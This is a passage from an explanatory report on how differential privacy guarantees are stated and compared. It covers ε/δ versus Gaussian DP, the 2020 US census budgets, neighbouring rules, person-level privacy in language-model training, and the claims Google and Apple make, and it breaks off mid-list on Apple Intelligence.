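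Even when two developers use the same δ, a single (ε, δ) pair can greatly understate the protection. Gomez and colleagues analysed the settings of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. Training took 2,000 steps, each using a sample of about a third of the 50,000 pictures, with noise 9.4 times the clipping length. The full trade-off curve shows that an attacker with a 10% false positive rate can correctly identify at most 61% of the training pictures. The run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone gives an upper bound of 99.95%.

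A pair of ε and δ describes a mechanism exactly only where its limit on an attacker's success touches the mechanism's true curve. For Gaussian noise with μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this happens at a false positive rate of about one in two million, and again at the opposite extreme, where the attacker accuses almost everybody. Between those points, the limit overstates how well an attacker can do against this mechanism, because it must also hold for another mechanism with the same ε and δ that would let an attacker do that well.

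For the two developers who announce ε = 2, the limit was 37% of the units at a 5% false positive rate. If a reader also knows that the mechanism is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise once, the limit drops to 13% at δ = 10⁻⁵ and to 10% at δ = 10⁻⁹.

Converting a guarantee to an (ε, δ) pair can also hide the fact that it rules out the worst failures. δ allows a mechanism to occasionally publish a record outright. zCDP and Gaussian DP forbid this, because under both, an attacker who can correctly claim that a record was in the data must also run some risk of a false claim. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, note that a developer who converts such a guarantee to an ε and a δ loses this assurance. Raising δ lowers the published ε but also makes an outright failure look more likely, even though the mechanism has not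 changed.

### The US census: 19.61, 17.44 or about 4

The 2020 US census is the best-documented case of one guarantee with several epsilons. In *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (June 2021), the bureau announced a total of ε = 19.61 for the redistricting data, the population figures that states use to draw electoral districts. A bureau bulletin, *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*, divided this into 17.14 for data on persons and 2.47 for data on housing units.

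An ε of 19.61 lets the probability of an output grow by a factor of more than 300 million, and the figure led to doubts about whether the census protected anyone. The bureau's budget document gives the overall ε as 17.44, but Terada and colleagues traced both numbers to the same guarantee.

The bureau did its accounting in zCDP, with ρ of about 2.556 for persons and 0.075 for housing units. It converted to approximate DP at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. There are two ways to get a total:

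- **Convert, then add.** The two values of ρ become ε = 17.14 and ε = 2.47, which add up to 19.61. The deltas add up too, so this total strictly belongs with δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.
- **Add, then convert.** The two values of ρ add up to 2.631, which becomes ε = 17.44 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

Adding first gives a smaller result because ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ in this range. The square roots of the two parts add up to about 1.87 (1.60 + 0.27), while the square root of the total is 1.62. The result also depends on the conversion formula. Terada and colleagues show that two formulas by Bun and Steinke would have given overall values of 18.20 and 17.73. Members of the census team wrote that they had used the Bun–Steinke conversion, but the bureau's published code contains a tighter formula by Canonne and colleagues, and only that one reproduces 17.44.

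For conversions from zCDP to Gaussian DP, however, Chen and colleagues prove that it is better to convert each guarantee before combining them. If two releases each have ρ = 0.5, converting each one and then combining them gives μ = 1.82, while adding them to get ρ = 1 and then converting gives μ = 1.86. So two careful developers with identical guarantees can publish different totals unless they agree on the order of the steps.

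Readers cannot judge the real strength of the census guarantee from either 19.61 or 17.44. JASON, a scientific advisory group that the bureau commissioned, calculated that ε = 19.61 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ limit an attacker with a 1% false positive rate to a true positive rate of at most 99.9999997%. When JASON searched over other values of δ for the most favourable pair, the limit fell only to 99.7%.

Terada and colleagues calculated a limit on the attacker's success directly from ρ, without first converting to approximate DP. An attack turns the published output into a "yes" or a "no", and by the post-processing rule this can't increase the privacy loss. The true and false positive rates of any attack must therefore satisfy the zCDP inequality for every α. For a given false positive rate, each α gives an upper limit on the true positive rate, and the lowest of these is the one to use. Riess, Gomez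 and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*, proved that no method can get a tighter limit from this kind of guarantee without more information about the mechanism.

The direct calculation gives a ceiling of 69.8% at a 1% false positive rate. Terada and colleagues then ask which pure DP guarantee would have the same ceiling at that point. Pure DP lets the true positive rate be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, and 69.8 is e^4.25, so the answer is ε = 4.25. Repeating the calculation at other false positive rates gives:

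| False positive rate | Ceiling from ε = 17.44 | Ceiling directly from ρ | Equivalent ε | Estimate with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.999% | 69.8% | 4.25 | 48.7% |
| 5% | over 99.999% | 94.7% | 2.94 | 74.2% |
| 10% | over 99.999% | 96.2% | 3.18 | 84.4% |

The equivalent ε rises again at a 10% false positive rate because the other half of the pure DP limit, which covers ruling a record out, determines it there. At that rate, the attacker correctly rules out 90% of absent records and wrongly rules out 3.8% of present ones, a ratio of about 24, or e^3.18.

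The last column also takes into account the type of noise the census algorithm adds, which is whole-number noise that closely resembles a bell curve. If the noise were exactly Gaussian, the guarantee would be μ = 2.29, with the lower success rates in the table. This is an approximation, not a proven limit, but there is good evidence for it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer et al., 2022) reports a simulation of the bureau's actual noise, with a million samples for each of two neighbouring datasets, and the estimates match the Gaussian figures to two decimal places.

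Terada and colleagues conclude that 19.61 should not be the main basis for judging the census, which seems right, since the figure reflects the conversion more than the noise. But the corrected numbers are hardly reassuring. An attacker who knows every other record and tolerates a 5% false positive rate could still detect a change in one record about three times out of four. Near and Darais report broad agreement that epsilons below 1 give strong protection, and the equivalent epsilons here are well above that. They also cover only datasets that agree on the figures the bureau publishes exactly, such as state populations.

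Some of the remaining slack comes from the privacy accounting. In *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private*, Su, Su and Wang (2024) used trade-off curves to analyse the census noise and found that between 8.50% and 13.76% of the privacy budget was unused at each of eight geographical levels, from the nation down to the block. The bureau could therefore have added less noise and still met its published guarantee. Readers also have to check which census release a number describes, because a later file on demographics and housing has its own budget of ρ = 4.9622 (Su, Su and Wang, 2026, *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*).

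### Proposal one: publish μ and check the fit

Gomez and colleagues want developers to replace ε at a fixed δ with a single μ. They propose the following procedure:

1. Use a numerical accountant to compute the mechanism's full trade-off curve.
2. Find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve is at least as pessimistic as the true one at every false positive rate.
3. Optionally, measure how far apart the two curves are. This measure is called regret.

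Regret is the most an attacker's chance of error could fall, across all the beliefs the attacker might start with, if the developer replaced the real mechanism with one that exactly matched the Gaussian curve. If regret is below 0.01, the published μ overstates the attacker's best advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) by at most two percentage points. Gomez and colleagues consider μ a practically complete description in that case.

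The CIFAR-10 run satisfies Gaussian DP with μ = 1.57 and a regret of about 0.001. Publishing only ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ has a regret of 0.217, and publishing only ρ has a regret of 0.218. As a rule of thumb, regret stays below 0.01 for any DP-SGD run with at least 400 steps and noise at least twice the clipping length. Runs with less noise may also fit well, but their regret has to be calculated, which takes seconds. For the census algorithm, under a budget that the bureau published in August 2022, Gomez and colleagues took a few seconds on a laptop to reproduce an analysis that had taken Su and colleagues over nine hours on 96 processors.

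Like ε and δ, μ and regret are two numbers. Gomez and colleagues argue, however, that μ is a valid limit whatever the regret, so readers can compare two values of μ directly. Two epsilons are comparable only at the same δ. Direct comparison is an advantage, though with high regret one limit may be tight and the other loose.

The method works badly, or not at all, for several kinds of mechanism:

- **Randomised response.** Gaussian DP is far too pessimistic at low false positive rates, and Gomez and colleagues give an example with a regret of 0.058.
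- **Mechanisms with only one known pair of ε and δ.** No finite μ is safe, because the pair leaves room for outright failures.
- **Mechanisms that privately pick the best option from a list.** Gomez and colleagues call the general case an open problem. Chen and colleagues have since found the best conversion for an important group of these, including the widely used exponential mechanism.

In such cases, Gomez and colleagues advise developers to publish the tightest guarantee they have, such as a table of the full curve or the value of ρ, along with the usual ε.

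In practice, few people have any feeling for μ. Existing advice is about ε, which has no unique translation into μ. Kulynych and Honkela match the two by the attacker's success at a chosen false positive rate. Pure DP with ε = 1 then corresponds to μ = 0.40 at a false positive rate of 1%, but to μ = 0.23 at a rate of one in 100,000. As a cautious rule, they divide ε by 5 to get μ, so a regulator who would accept pure DP at ε = 1 should ask for μ of about 0.2. If very rare events don't matter, they suggest dividing by 3.

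### Proposal two: publish an equivalent ε

Terada and colleagues prefer to keep the familiar scale. They would have organisations publish the equivalent ε from the census example, always with the false positive rate at which it holds. If an attacker with false positive rate a can reach a true positive rate of at most g, the equivalent ε is the larger of

ln(g/a) and ln((1 − a)/(1 − g)).

This works for any mechanism with a known limit on the attacker's success, and it adds no further looseness at the chosen point. It also makes the two proposals easy to connect. For example, the CIFAR-10 run that its trainers described as ε = 8 has μ = 1.57, which gives an equivalent ε of 3.1 at a false positive rate of 1%, 2.2 at 5% and 1.8 at 10%.

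But the result now depends on the choice of false positive rate, much as it depended on the choice of δ before. At a rate of one in 100,000, the same run has an equivalent ε of 5.9. A developer who wanted a flattering number could publish only the value at 10%. Terada and colleagues reply that a false positive rate at least describes a real attack, whereas a "negligible" δ has no such clear meaning. They recommend reporting the range of equivalent ε over a stated interval of false positive rates. For the census, equivalent ε runs from 2.93 to 4.25 for rates between 1% and 10%. Two developers would still have to use the same interval for their ranges to be comparable.

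An equivalent ε of 2.94 at a 5% false positive rate does not mean that the census satisfies pure DP with ε = 2.94. Equivalent epsilons also cannot be added across releases. Two Gaussian releases with μ = 1 each have an equivalent ε of 1.65 at the 5% rate, but together they have μ = 1.41 and an equivalent ε of 2.1, not 3.3. Anyone calculating the total loss over several releases therefore also needs the original ρ or μ, which Terada and colleagues include in their suggested format.

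### A test with Laplace and Gaussian noise

Terada and colleagues compare the formats on a simple problem. Two organisations publish the same count, with a sensitivity of 1. One adds Laplace noise and the other adds Gaussian noise, both with a variance of 2, so the results are equally accurate on average. The Laplace mechanism satisfies pure DP with ε = 1. These are the highest true positive rates that an attacker can reach:

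| False positive rate | Laplace | Gaussian | Equivalent ε, Laplace | Equivalent ε, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 17.4% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 25% | 63.2% | 51.3% | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 81.6% | 76.0% | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Laplace noise protects better against an attacker who rarely makes false accusations, and Gaussian noise protects better against one who makes them often. The true curves cross at a false accusation rate somewhere between 10% and 25%.

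They cross because the two kinds of noise spread privacy loss differently across outputs. With Laplace noise, the loss never exceeds 1 in either direction, but it reaches that maximum in about 68% of outputs. With Gaussian noise, the loss is that large in only about 18% of outputs, but in a few it is much larger, and a cautious attacker can wait for those.

The format used to state a guarantee can change which mechanism looks safer. In approximate DP at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the Laplace mechanism has ε = 1 and the Gaussian mechanism has ε = 4.49, so Laplace noise looks much safer. In Gaussian DP, the Laplace mechanism needs μ = 1.03 and the Gaussian mechanism has μ = 0.71, so Gaussian noise looks safer. Each format describes one mechanism exactly or nearly so, and the other loosely. The choice of δ matters little here, because the Gaussian mechanism's ε ranges from 3.31 at δ = 10⁻⁶ to 5.43 at δ = 10⁻¹⁴,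 and Laplace noise looks safer throughout.

The equivalent ε passes this test more clearly than the other proposal because it gives the correct order at every false positive rate in the table, but it gives a separate value for each rate instead of a single answer. The fit check in Gomez and colleagues' procedure also detects the problem. They measured a regret of 0.037 for a Laplace mechanism with the same noise scale, well above their threshold of 0.01, so a careful reader would know not to rely on its μ alone.

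Neither mechanism is more private than the other against every attacker, so no formula could produce a single correct ranking here. The partial order of definitions also leaves some pairs unranked. To rank the two mechanisms, someone has to decide which false positive rates matter. Low rates are probably the most relevant for an attack that aims to expose particular people with confidence, and that favours Laplace noise in this example.

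Researchers who ignore the problem can also reach wrong conclusions about accuracy. Suppose they compare Laplace and Gaussian noise "at ε = 1", using δ = 10⁻⁹ for the Gaussian mechanism. By Gomez and colleagues' conversion table, that requires μ = 0.18, which gives the Gaussian noise roughly 15 times the variance of the Laplace noise. Gaussian noise would then look very inaccurate, largely because of how the guarantee is stated. Terada and colleagues point out that several studies of official statistics, including some of their own earlier work, matched the two mechanisms in this way.

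For AI models the problem is usually milder. Developers who use DP-SGD all add Gaussian noise, and with enough noise and enough steps their trade-off curves are close to curves from a single Gaussian family, which never cross each other. Readers can rank two such runs by μ with little loss of information if both developers publish the noise level, the sampling rate and the number of steps, or a μ computed from them. They usually can't recover the curve from ε and δ alone.

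## Whose data is protected, and against what change?

Even a full trade-off curve describes only how well an attacker can tell two neighbouring datasets apart, not which datasets count as neighbours. Two developers can publish the same definition with the same ε and δ while one hides whether a record was in the training data and the other hides what the record contained. They may also differ in whether they protect single records or all of a person's records.

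### Three neighbouring rules

Suppose a clinic has three records: Ana has diabetes, Ben does not, and Cara does. Each of the three common neighbouring rules pairs this dataset with different neighbours:

| Rule | Example of a neighbour | What the attacker tries to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Add-or-remove | Ana: yes, Ben: no | Whether Cara's record is in the data |
| Substitution | Ana: yes, Ben: no, Cara: no | Which of two possible records is in the data |
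| Blank-out | Ana: yes, Ben: no, (blank) | Whether Cara's record is in the data, when the number of places is known |

The names vary from paper to paper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) lists "unbounded DP" as another name for add-or-remove and "bounded DP" as another name for substitution, which it calls "edit". Other researchers write "swap" or "replace-one" for substitution and "zero-out" for blank-out.

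Add-or-remove suits people who are deciding whether to let a developer use their data at all. But neighbouring datasets then differ in size, so the number of records also becomes private, which greatly complicates the analysis of a training run, as Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*. Blank-out avoids this by putting a blank in the removed record's place, which keeps the size the same. In DP-SGD, the blank is a record whose gradient is always zero, so it doesn't affect the model. When the program draws each record into a batch independently, add-or-remove and blank-out lead to the same privacy analysis, according to *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024), so readers can compare the two guarantees directly.

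Substitution is often more demanding. Pillutla and colleagues give the example of a sum of gradients that each lie between −1 and 1. Blanking a record changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing a gradient of 1 with a gradient of −1 changes it by 2, so μ is twice as large under substitution with the same Gaussian noise. At δ = 10⁻⁵, noise that gives μ = 1 and ε = 4.4 under blank-out gives μ = 2 and ε = 10 under substitution.

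For other calculations, the two rules give the same ε. Adding a patient or changing one patient's diagnosis changes the clinic's count of diabetics by at most 1, so a count with Laplace noise has the same ε either way. Readers therefore can't correct for the neighbouring rule by doubling or halving every ε.

### Converting in one direction

Every add-or-remove guarantee implies some substitution guarantee, because replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) uses this idea in a short proof. Let D contain the record x, let D′ contain x′ in its place, and let C be the dataset with neither. D and C are neighbours under add-or-remove, and so are C and D′. Applying the guarantee twice gives

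Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(C) ∈ S] + δ
≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ) + δ
= e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

An add-or-remove guarantee of (ε, δ) therefore becomes a substitution guarantee of (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ). For example, (1, 10⁻⁵) becomes about (2, 3.7 × 10⁻⁵). For an attacker with a 5% false positive rate, the limit on the true positive rate rises from 14% to 37%. A developer who wants to keep δ at 10⁻⁵ may have to more than double ε, as in the Gaussian example, where ε rose from 4.4 to 10.

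*Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (Chaudhuri and Courtade, 2025) notes that there is no general conversion back from substitution DP to add-or-remove DP. Suppose the clinic publishes its exact number of patients. Substituting one patient for another never changes that number, so the publication satisfies substitution DP with ε = 0. But removing Cara's record changes the number from 3 to 2, so an attacker who knows about the other patients can always tell whether her record is in the dataset. The publication therefore doesn't satisfy add-or-remove DP for any finite ε. Chaining substitutions doesn't help, because they never change the size of the dataset.

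This obstacle is smaller in practice. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) notes that replacing a record with a null value can stand in for removing it. If a mechanism accepts null values, a substitution guarantee carries over to add-or-remove with the same ε and δ. The clinic's exact count would no longer satisfy substitution DP if null records were allowed, because blanking Cara's record would change the total. DP-SGD can handle blank records, so a developer who reports a substitution guarantee for a training run can usually claim the same ε or a smaller one under the other two rules.

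### An attack that exceeds the published epsilon

Most software libraries for private training calculate ε under the add-or-remove definition. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this protects against an attacker who knows that someone's record is in the data and wants to learn its contents.

The researchers chose a target record and made a substitute that would push the model in the opposite direction during training. They trained half of their models on data with the target and half on data with the substitute. An attacker then had to work out which of the two records each finished model had been trained on. The researchers used the attacker's error rates, with a margin for chance, to calculate a lower limit on the privacy loss.

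Their main experiment used ViT-B-16, an image model already trained on a large public collection of pictures. They retrained only its final layer, with DP-SGD, on 500 pictures from CIFAR-10. Each run took 500 steps, and each picture had a 100%, 25% or 6.25% chance of being in any given batch. They trained 2,500 models in each of three repeats.

In the strongest version of the attack, Pradhan and colleagues inserted gradients directly into training. They picked the model parameter that normally changes least. The target's gradient pushed this parameter one way by the full clipping length, and the substitute's pushed it the other way. The attacker only had to check which way the parameter had moved.

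In a more realistic version, the attacker could change only the training data. The substitute was an artificial picture, the target picture with a wrong label, or a real picture whose gradient pointed away from the target's. The attacker compared the finished model's scores for the two records. Pradhan and colleagues also tried both versions on two other models:

| Model | Inserted gradients | Inserted records |
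|---|---|---|
| Image model, final layer retrained on CIFAR-10 | Loss above the add-or-remove limit | Above it at high sampling rates, weaker at low ones |
| Text classifier, final layer trained on 5,000 film-review sentences | Loss close to the substitution limit | Above the add-or-remove limit, but well short of the substitution limit |
| Small network trained from scratch on 50,000 shopping records | Loss close to the substitution limit | Not above the add-or-remove limit |

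The measured losses were consistent with the substitution guarantee throughout. The two limits can differ widely. In one setting where every batch contained every picture, the noise gave ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ under substitution and ε = 4.4 under add-or-remove, so a developer could truthfully publish either number for the same model.

The attacks with inserted records were less reliable. They became weaker later in training, and their success depended on the clipping length, the learning rate and the number of steps. But an attack gives only a lower limit on the privacy loss, so a weak one doesn't prove that the loss is small. At low sampling rates, the estimates were still rising when Pradhan and colleagues reached 2,500 models, so the true loss was probably higher than they measured.

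These results are consistent with the theory. An add-or-remove guarantee with ε limits how well an attacker can tell D from C, the dataset without the target. The experiment required the attacker to tell D from D′, which is two changes away, a removal and an addition. For that pair, the guarantee implies only 2ε and a larger δ, and the attacks stayed within the substitution limit. It would be a mistake to read an add-or-remove ε as a limit on what an attacker can learn about the contents of a record.

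The relevant rule depends on what needs to stay secret. Add-or-remove is the natural choice if being a patient at the clinic is itself sensitive. If everyone knows that Cara is a patient and only her diagnosis is secret, the relevant figure is the one for substitution.

### From one record to one person

The unit of privacy is a separate choice from the neighbouring rule. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), for example, defines add-or-remove and substitution once for general units and again for users, with all of a user's records changing together. The main units are:

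| Unit | What one unit contains | Who is less protected than ε suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence, as in VaultGemma | A stretch of text up to a fixed length | The author of a text that spans several sequences |
| Record | One training example, such as an email | Anyone with several records |
| Document | One complete text | The author of several documents |
| Device | All the data from one phone or computer | Anyone with several devices |
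| Person per day | All the data from one person on one day | Anyone who contributes on several days |
| Person | All the data from one person | Anyone whose details appear in several other people's data |

To find out what a guarantee for one unit means for someone with k units, we can repeat the two-step argument k times. If a mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP for one unit, it satisfies approximate DP for any k units together, with

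kε and δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This is the group privacy formula. For k = 2 it gives the conversion from add-or-remove to substitution. Starting from ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the guarantee deteriorates quickly:

| Units from one person | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.000037 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.00086 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 13 | 13 | above 1, so no guarantee |

Real datasets reach such numbers. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, counted each sender's records in a training set of emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had 2 records, the average was 13.2, and one sender had 5,049. If a developer protected each record with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula would give no guarantee to a sender with 13 or more records.

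By the same formula, the two developers who announce ε = 2 could offer very different protection. If the first protects whole people, an attacker with a 5% false positive rate can detect at most 37% of them. If the second protects single emails, someone with two emails has ε = 4, and the limit rises to 98%.

Converting a record-level guarantee into a person-level one requires the definition, ε, δ and k, the largest number of records that any one person contributed. k is a property of the dataset. A developer can limit it by keeping at most a fixed number of records per person, but only if the developer knows whose records they are. That information is often missing for text from the open web.

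The general formula overstates the privacy loss for many mechanisms. Under Gaussian DP, a guarantee of μ for one unit becomes kμ for k units. Running k mechanisms on the same data increases μ only by a factor of the square root of k. The guarantee for k units is weaker because one person's k records can all shift a single result in the same direction.

### Training models to protect whole people

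Developers can also plan for person-level protection before training. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) describe two ways to adapt DP-SGD:

- **Sample records.** The program keeps a limited number of records from each person and runs ordinary DP-SGD on them, with enough extra noise to protect all of a person's records together.
- **Sample people.** The program draws a random batch of people, averages the gradients from each person's records, and clips that average. Each person then has the same maximum influence on a step, however many records they have.

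A developer that clips each person's average doesn't need to know the largest k, but still has to know which records belong to the same person.

When the program samples records, the person-level guarantee that can be proved depends heavily on the calculation used. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact guarantee for this method and compares it with the general group privacy calculation. The comparison covers runs of 2,000 steps with a 1% sampling rate and a cap of up to 10 records per person. Under the general calculation, ε grew exponentially with the cap, and with less noise there was no usable result at higher caps. Under the new calculation, ε grew almost in proportion to the cap.

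Charles and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model with 350 million parameters on news articles and on questions and answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. Both methods improved the model, and sampling people usually worked better than sampling records. They report that this advantage is greatest when privacy has to be strong or the computing budget is large. In their later summary, however, Ganesh and Charles write that sampling records did better on the news articles when privacy was strong, so it is unclear which method is better for strong privacy.

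In these experiments, Charles and colleagues shuffled the data and used fixed-size batches, but calculated ε as if the program had drawn each batch at random. They consider this acceptable for comparing algorithms but warn against it for reporting guarantees on sensitive data, because shuffling can give weaker privacy than random sampling.

Chua and colleagues measured the cost in accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 125 million parameters, on the Enron emails and on BookSum, a collection of book summaries. The table gives the perplexity of their models when they sampled people. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better:

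| Guarantee | Enron emails | BookSum |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 35.08 | 27.43 |
| ε = 1 | 33.36 | 27.29 |
| ε = 3 | 30.98 | 27.15 |
| ε = 8 | 28.32 | 27.02 |
| No privacy | 18.64 | 24.12 |

Even at ε = 8, perplexity was 52% higher than without privacy on the emails and 12% higher on the book summaries. Sampling records gave nearly the same results, for instance a perplexity of 33.50 on the emails at ε = 1. With that method, the best cap on records per sender depended on ε, because a higher cap keeps more data but requires more noise. Among caps of 2, 5 and 10, the best was 5 at ε = 1 and 10 at ε = 8.

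Chua and colleagues used the sender as the unit of protection in their email experiment. BookSum does not include authors' names, so there they protected each book instead, and an author with three books in the dataset has a weaker guarantee than an author with one. They describe both experiments as "user-level" DP, and a reader who saw only that label and ε would not know that the units differed.

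Both studies covered only fine-tuning and used models that are tiny by today's standards. They show that person-level training is feasible, but they are weak evidence about the burden it would place on a developer of a frontier model.

### Secrets in other people's documents

For text, even a person-level guarantee can miss what people care about. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) describes an email in the Enron collection in which an employee sent his wife's Social Security number to a colleague. The wife didn't write the email, so if the unit is everything one person wrote, removing her unit leaves her number in the data.

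She still gets some protection from the guarantee for her husband. If the number appears only in his emails, that guarantee also limits how much the model can reveal about it. If colleagues repeat the number in their own emails, the group privacy formula applies, with k as the number of people who wrote it down, so the protection weakens as more people mention it.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* argues that many secrets still need protection when a large number of people write about them. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of highly sensitive offshore financial records, and communicated about them in secret for over a year before they published. No fixed group size k separates private facts from public ones, so a developer can't solve the problem by choosing a larger k.

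One reply is to enlarge the unit to every conversation a person took part in, which would cover messages to the wife as well as from her. However, two friends can discuss Alice's divorce in a conversation she never joined, and removing all her conversations would leave theirs in place.

Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, developed a version of this reply for model training. They attribute each email to its sender and all its recipients. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in the text of emails that one person sent or received. The guarantee would limit what the model could reveal about a secret even if every email to or from Alice contained it.

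Capping each person's emails becomes harder under this rule, because dropping one email affects everyone on it. In one example from Ganesh and colleagues, four people exchange five emails, and Bob sent or received four of them. A cap of two emails per person leaves only three emails for training. Finding the largest selection is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Ganesh and colleagues instead use a simple "greedy" procedure. It compared well with more elaborate variants in most of their tests, though it tends to select emails with fewer people on them.

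Their guarantee has two main limits. It requires reliable information about who took part in each exchange, which email has but much web text lacks. It also treats the pattern of who wrote to whom as fixed, so it protects the text of Alice's emails to a clinic but does not formally hide that she wrote to one. A stricter definition would also hide that contact, but Ganesh and colleagues write that current methods for achieving it would not scale even to modest models. They know of only very fragile examples in which their approach would violate the stricter definition, and they consider realistic attacks unlikely.

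*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* acknowledges that differential privacy guarantees people only the protection they would get by withholding their own data. That is valuable for a search history, where the secrets are mostly in one person's data, but much less valuable for gossip, where they are also in other people's. The paper also grants that models often leak less than the proven limit allows, but a developer who relies on this has no guarantee that it will hold.

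Developers can still be compared despite this objection, but they also need to disclose which users they assign each record to. Suppose two companies train on email and both announce "user-level" DP with ε = 2. The first assigns each message only to its sender, while the second also assigns it to the recipients. If three friends mention a secret in their emails to Bob, the guarantee for that secret is ε = 6 at the first company and ε = 2 at the second.

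## What have AI developers claimed about privacy, and which claims can be compared?

Google, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic have all made public privacy claims, but they cover very different things: a model's training text, words typed on a phone, or statistics about chatbot use. Some claims are formal guarantees with an ε, and others are test results or promises about storage.

### VaultGemma and repeated documents

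VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ protects a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose someone's ten-digit phone number appears in a single training sequence, and a model that never saw the sequence would produce the number with a probability of one in 10 billion. Training on the sequence can raise that probability to at most

e² × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 1 in 1.2 billion. In Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna write that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence. They add that it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain.

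A document can appear in more than one sequence. According to *VaultGemma*, Google built the training mixture by sampling documents from many source datasets, some more heavily than others. The same document could enter the mixture up to seven times, each time as a separate unit of privacy, although the number was below three for most sources.

If a short document lands in seven different sequences, the group privacy formula gives the following guarantee for all seven together:

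ε = 7 × 2 = 14 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ × (e¹⁴ − 1)/(e² − 1) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The table shows what this means for the phone number:

| Sequences with the number | ε | δ | Highest probability that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 160 million |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 7,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | 1 in 18 |
| 14 | 28 | above 1 | no limit |

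Google's sampling can include a document at most seven times, but the document may reach more than seven sequences. Google packed documents into sequences of a fixed length, so even a short document can be split across two. If all seven copies were split this way, they would reach 14 sequences, and the formula gives no guarantee for that many. Each copy of a 5,000-token document spans at least five sequences. This spread matters more for a medical history that runs through the whole document than for a phone number that appears once.

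Widely copied text can get even less protection, because the limit of seven sequences applies to each document in the source datasets. A letter that 20 websites have reposted may count as 20 documents. Unless Google's filters removed the duplicates, the letter could appear in 140 sequences or more.

These figures are upper bounds, and the real privacy loss is probably much smaller because the group privacy formula is often very loose for DP-SGD. Google published the noise level (0.614 times the clipping length), the number of steps and the expected batch size, so other researchers could calculate a tighter guarantee for seven sequences. Google's tests detected no memorised training text, but such tests can't rule it out.

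Even VaultGemma's model card on Hugging Face, where people download the model, gives ε and δ but omits the 1,024-token unit and the neighbouring rule, which a reader has to find elsewhere. The card refers to "individual training examples", which a reader could easily take to mean whole documents.

### Keyboards and phones

Google also uses DP to train the models that suggest the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard. In federated training, each phone trains a copy of the model on the text typed there and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. The system clips each phone's changes, sums them across thousands of phones and adds Gaussian noise. The typed text stays on the phone, but users still have to trust Google to add the noise.

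Zheng Xu and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that more than 20 Gboard models satisfied zCDP with ρ between 0.2 and 2. In February 2024 Google reported ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for more than 30 models. The unit is one device, regardless of how much its owner types, and the neighbouring rule is blank-out. The guarantee covers a single training run on data from phones, but not the public web text Google used to pretrain the models or the experiments it used to choose the training settings.

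An ε of 13.69 looks almost worthless partly because of the format. Gaussian noise with ρ = 2 has μ = 2, so an attacker with a 5% false positive rate can detect at most 64% of the devices. That is weak protection, but the limit from ε = 13.69 alone would be above 99.999%.

Apple uses local DP, in which each device adds noise to data before sending it. In 2017 Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined the macOS code that collected statistics on emoji, new words and two kinds of search suggestion. They found that ε was 1 or 2 for each piece of data, but that the system allowed a total of up to 16 each day, or 480 in a 30-day month in the worst case. Apple disputed these totals and argued that it did not link a person's reports to each other. The same system can therefore be described by an ε of 2 for one report or an ε of 480 for everything a device might send in a month.

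Apple has since applied local DP to Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices. In April 2025 it described two uses:

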